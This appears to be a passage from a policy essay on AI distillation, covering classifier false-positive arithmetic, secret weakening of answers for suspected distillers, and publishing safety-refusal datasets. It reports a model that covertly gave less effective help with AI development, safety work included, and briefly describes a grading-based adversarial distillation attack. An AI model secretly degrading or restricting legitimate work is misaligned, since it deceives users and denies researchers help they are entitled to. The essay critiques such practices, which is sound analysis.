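A university team that collected 100,000 safety answers over a weekend may look like a distiller, because technically it is one. Help Net Security lists round-the-clock use and new accounts that quickly reach their maximum usage among the warning signs, and the team would show both. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that a large business customer or someone running benchmarks can show the same signs. SecureWorld adds that, now that the advice is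 public, legitimate heavy users may wonder whether they are getting weakened answers.

Anthropic puts its distillation classifier's false positive rate at less than 0.1 per cent, according to *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Even at such a low rate, many flagged accounts could be innocent if distillers are rare. Suppose the rate applied to accounts and was exactly 0.1 per cent, and that 1,000 of a million accounts belonged to distillers. A classifier that caught 90 per cent of them would flag 900 distillers and 999 innocent customers, so more than half of those flagged would be innocent. If distillers held a tenth of the accounts, about one flagged account in 100 would be innocent.

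Customers who are wrongly blocked can complain, but those who get weakened answers may never know. Anthropic tried secret weakening for a different purpose in June 2026. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) describes a paragraph in the model's 319-page safety document. The paragraph disclosed that Fable 5 would, without telling users, give less effective help with advanced AI development, such as building systems to train large models. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic.

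Researchers objected within hours. Nathan Lambert, whose team had published the Tülu 3 safety data, called the policy "anti-science". Training a model to refuse dangerous requests is also AI development, so a team working on safety could easily have triggered the hidden restriction. Anthropic apologised, made the restriction visible, and admitted that users might see more false positives while it refined its classifiers. Fortune (2026) reports that flagged requests now openly go to Opus 4.8 and that programmers receive a reason. The agencies' advice, issued three months later, would bring back the same secrecy for suspected distillers.

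### Permission to copy only the refusals

Companies already allow some distillation. OpenAI and others offer distillation tools to business customers, and Black Forest Labs distilled its premium image generator into smaller open versions, according to the think tank CNAS (2026). The US government does not oppose the practice in general. Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House's science office, called legitimate distillation a "vital part" of creating open models (quoted by LawAI).

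These permissions are not limited to safety. The public-domain licences on the constitution and the Model Spec cover the documents but not the models' answers, and OpenAI's ban on using its models' output to train substitutes also applies to safety data.

An exemption for safety data would be hard to enforce by checking individual requests. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes a form of attack that involves asking a model to grade answers and explain its criteria in full. A small developer would send almost the same request if it asked a frontier model to judge the refusals of the developer's own model and explain the verdicts.

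A provider could avoid this problem by publishing the answers itself, and developers would not need accounts. Generating 100,000 answers would cost about 1,350 dollars at the length and price used earlier for Conmy's experiment. The provider could correct the mistakes it knows about before release and issue a new version when it finds others. It could include the reasons for each refusal without revealing how its model solves programming problems.

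Such a set would still spread one company's judgement and show attackers roughly where the model's limits are. The company would also have to choose its examples carefully, since the partly helpful answers in the o1-mini data seem to have made small student models less safe. If two companies answered the same questions, developers could compare the answers and send the ones that differed to local reviewers.
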